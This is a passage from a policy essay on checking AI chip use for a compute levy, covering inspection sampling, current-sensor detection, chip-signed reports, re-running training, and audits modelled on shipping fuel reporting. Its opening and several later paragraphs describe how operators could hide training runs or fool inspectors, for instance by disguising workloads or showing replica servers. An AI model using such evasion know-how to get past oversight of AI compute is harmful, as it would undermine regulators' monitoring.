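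The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the software detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. No developer would double its computing to avoid a charge of less than 1%, although a government with a forbidden project might. The detection method still needs a trial at a real data centre.

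### Inspection

Inspectors can check chips directly without counting all of them. Suppose an owner has 100,000 GPUs in a building and leaves 5% of them off its return. An inspector who picks 45 chips at random and looks up their serial numbers has a 90% chance of finding at least one that is missing from the return. If the owner leaves out only 1%, the inspector has to pick 230 for the same chance.

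The inspector must also make sure the chips are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly replaced equipment that had already gone to China with replica servers that didn't work but had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

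Unlike the smugglers, who needed to show chips that had left, a company avoiding a levy would want to conceal chips that were still there. Inspectors would have to look for locked rooms and for more power and cooling equipment than the declared chips need.

This also limits the usefulness of some cheaper substitutes for a visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to send in chips chosen at random from a register within a day or two. That would confirm that registered chips exist, but it could not reveal any that the owner had kept off the register. Live video from the site is another option, though AI can now generate convincing fake footage.

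Visits to declared sites also will not uncover undeclared ones. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis which found that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

A hidden site just below that size would reduce levy revenue by at most $1.75 million a year. But at the pace Meta reported, it could train a model like Llama 3.1 405B in a little over four months, using almost four times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. Enforcing a treaty on dangerous training would therefore require finding this site, even though a levy could work without it.

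Inspectors could also leave instruments behind. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. Software learned how the current behaved during the chip's declared activity (answering queries or standing idle) and raised an alarm whenever the current didn't match. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

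The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When training made up 5% of the recording used to set the alarm level, the software missed every instance of one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and then run some training themselves to test the alarm. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, so the results may not carry over to a large cluster.

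Under an hourly levy, the sensor would mainly be used to check a provider's claim that chips were unsold and idle. If the provider already pays the levy for every hour on a chip, using that chip for training wouldn't add to the bill. The levy would also leave little money for the equipment, since it would raise only $175 a year from an H100 in constant use.

### Usage reports signed by the chip

A chip could in principle report its own use. Modern AI chips contain a secret key that can sign a message, so the recipient can confirm which chip sent it. For a levy, the message would need to contain only the period covered and the hours the chip ran.

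The proposal to monitor AI through records kept by the chips goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which aimed to detect training runs that broke an agreed rule. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software would store a hash of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing it. The developer would have to keep a record of its training and show that the record accounts for the stored hash. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and governments would track new chips from the factory so that owners couldn't conceal any.

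The sampling works much like the count of serial numbers. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a 30-day training run of about 10^25 operations. At full speed the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total, and each chip used has a 95% chance of storing at least one hash during the month. Inspectors who examine about 63 random chips a month have a 90% chance of finding one that took part. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, would be enough to catch a run of that size anywhere among 10 million faster chips worldwide.

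Belfield builds on this by proposing that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised reports of how much the chips are in use. In one version, which Belfield credits to Shavit, the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to random chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors would later check the reports against what they found on site. An International AI Agency could monitor compliance remotely and, in time, send its own auditors.

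These reports would suit a levy well because they contain amounts but not content. But Kimpson and colleagues note in their study of covert compute that such reports would require monitoring software that resists tampering and can prove to an outsider that it is genuine, and that no such software exists yet.

The closest thing to it is a check on a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes, which gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing a version that should first appear on its Blackwell chips. They cite estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check would help settle which country should collect the levy on a chip, but it wouldn't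 count hours.

Signed reports have further gaps. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so the design includes inspections for tampering. Many chips already in use lack the necessary hardware. A chip also sends no report if it is switched off or if its owner has disabled reporting. The levy could charge the owner for every hour without a report unless the owner proved that the chip was off.

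### Re-running part of the work

The most intrusive check is to repeat some of the declared computation. An auditor takes a saved copy of the model from partway through training, repeats the next stretch on trusted machines, and compares the result with the developer's next saved copy. This requires access to the model, the training data and the code.

Shavit ruled out repeating a whole training run because developers would refuse to reveal their data, the repeat would take as much computing as the original, and small differences between machines would probably prevent an exact match. Checking short samples of the run takes less computing but still requires access to the data.

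When an auditor re-runs the declared work and the results match, this confirms that the developer did that work, but not that it did nothing else. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that combining re-running with power readings could lower the upper limit on hidden work from 116% of the chip's capacity to 34%, and to 5.9% under several further assumptions. However, the auditor has to know how fast the chip was running, and no method of finding this out is ready for use. If the speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 100%.

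*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record that would make false declarations harder. Equipment on the line between a data centre and the outside world would store timestamped hashes of all the traffic. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method does not cover machines that the operator never declared.

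Re-running computing work to check the reported figures costs too much for a small levy. A charge of 0.5% on $1 billion of computing raises $5 million, while repeating 1% of the work would cost about $10 million. Re-running would be worth considering only if the levy were charged on operations, and then only for short samples of a few very large runs whose declared size looked implausible.

### How the shipping industry reports its fuel

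Shipping has had an international system for reporting a physical quantity since 2019. Ships of 5,000 gross tonnage or more on international voyages must record how much of each fuel they use. These ships emit about 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide. Each year the shipping company sends the total to the ship's flag state, the country where it is registered. The flag state, or a private classification society acting for it, checks the figures, issues a statement of compliance and forwards the data to the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The IMO designed its database to keep individual ships anonymous.

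A ship can measure its fuel use by adding up its delivery notes and adjusting for what is left in the tanks, by using flow meters, or by regularly measuring the tank levels. Each method has its own errors. Tank readings change with the ship's tilt and motion, and converting volume to tonnes requires the fuel's temperature and density. Flow meters drift if nobody recalibrates them. Some suppliers have overstated deliveries by blowing air into the fuel to increase its apparent volume. Singapore has required meters that measure mass for fuel-oil deliveries since 2017.

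These errors are usually a few per cent, which would be small enough for a levy on computing. But fuel use is easier to check than computing, because almost all ships buy their fuel from someone else, so a supplier's record exists for nearly every tonne. Owners of AI chips can use them without buying computing from anyone, which leaves no such record.

The shipping system also has a weakness that a levy would share. Flag states compete for the fees they earn from registering ships, so a state may gain by being lenient. A country that wanted to attract data centres would have the same incentive.

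Seven years of reporting have not yet led to a charge. In April 2025 the IMO approved draft rules that would charge ships for emissions above a set limit. Governments postponed adoption for a year that October, after the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported a global fee. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that they put off the decision again on 4 December 2026.

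Negotiators will work on a new text next April. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that, under the current outline, the shipping emissions rules would take effect in 2029 and the first compliance period would start in January 2030. The new text is weaker than the measures agreed in 2025, according to *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026).

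The main dispute is over whether the charge should be compulsory, not how to measure fuel. The European Union and some Pacific island states support a compulsory charge, while the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose it. Governments could have the same dispute over AI even if they could measure every GPU's use perfectly.

### Who would audit, and what happens if a state refuses

National tax authorities are the obvious first auditors, because they can already demand a company's books. Few of them employ people who could tell a working B200 from a replica, so they would need outside help. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited private auditors for export controls. A levy could use the same firms, provided the tax authority chose them rather than the company under audit.

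Belfield contrasts two models of international oversight. An agency like the IAEA would monitor companies and facilities and might inspect them itself, while a body like the IMO would certify each country's own system of oversight. The IMO model suits a small levy better, because the international body could repeat a sample of national audits without putting its own inspectors in every data centre. The IMO has required its member states to undergo audits since 2016.

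The levy's auditors should be separate from any safety inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national AI safety institutes that would audit developers and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If the same officials collected the levy, an honest return could lead them to pause a developer's work, so the developer would have far more than 0.5% to gain from a false one.

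If a company refuses an audit, the tax authority can use sales records to estimate how many chips it has and charge it for installed capacity, as it would an owner with poor records. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A tax authority doesn't need to presume guilt, because it can collect the estimated amount without proving wrongdoing.

The agency could estimate a state's bill in the same way. Suppose a state admits no auditors, but sales records and satellite images suggest it has between 400,000 and 600,000 H100s. The agency could charge it for 600,000, or $105 million a year, and lower the bill to $70 million if an audit confirmed the smaller number. This would give the state a reason to admit auditors.

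A state might not pay. An IAEA member loses its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years, and an AI agency could adopt the same rule. Belfield proposes a much stronger sanction, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. This could be effective against a state that depends on imported chips, but it would be out of proportion to a missed payment of a few million dollars.

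The threat would have no effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and less and less effect on China as it makes more of its own chips. If either refused to take part, the agency could publish an estimate of what that country owed, but it would have to charge the remaining members a high enough rate to cover its budget.
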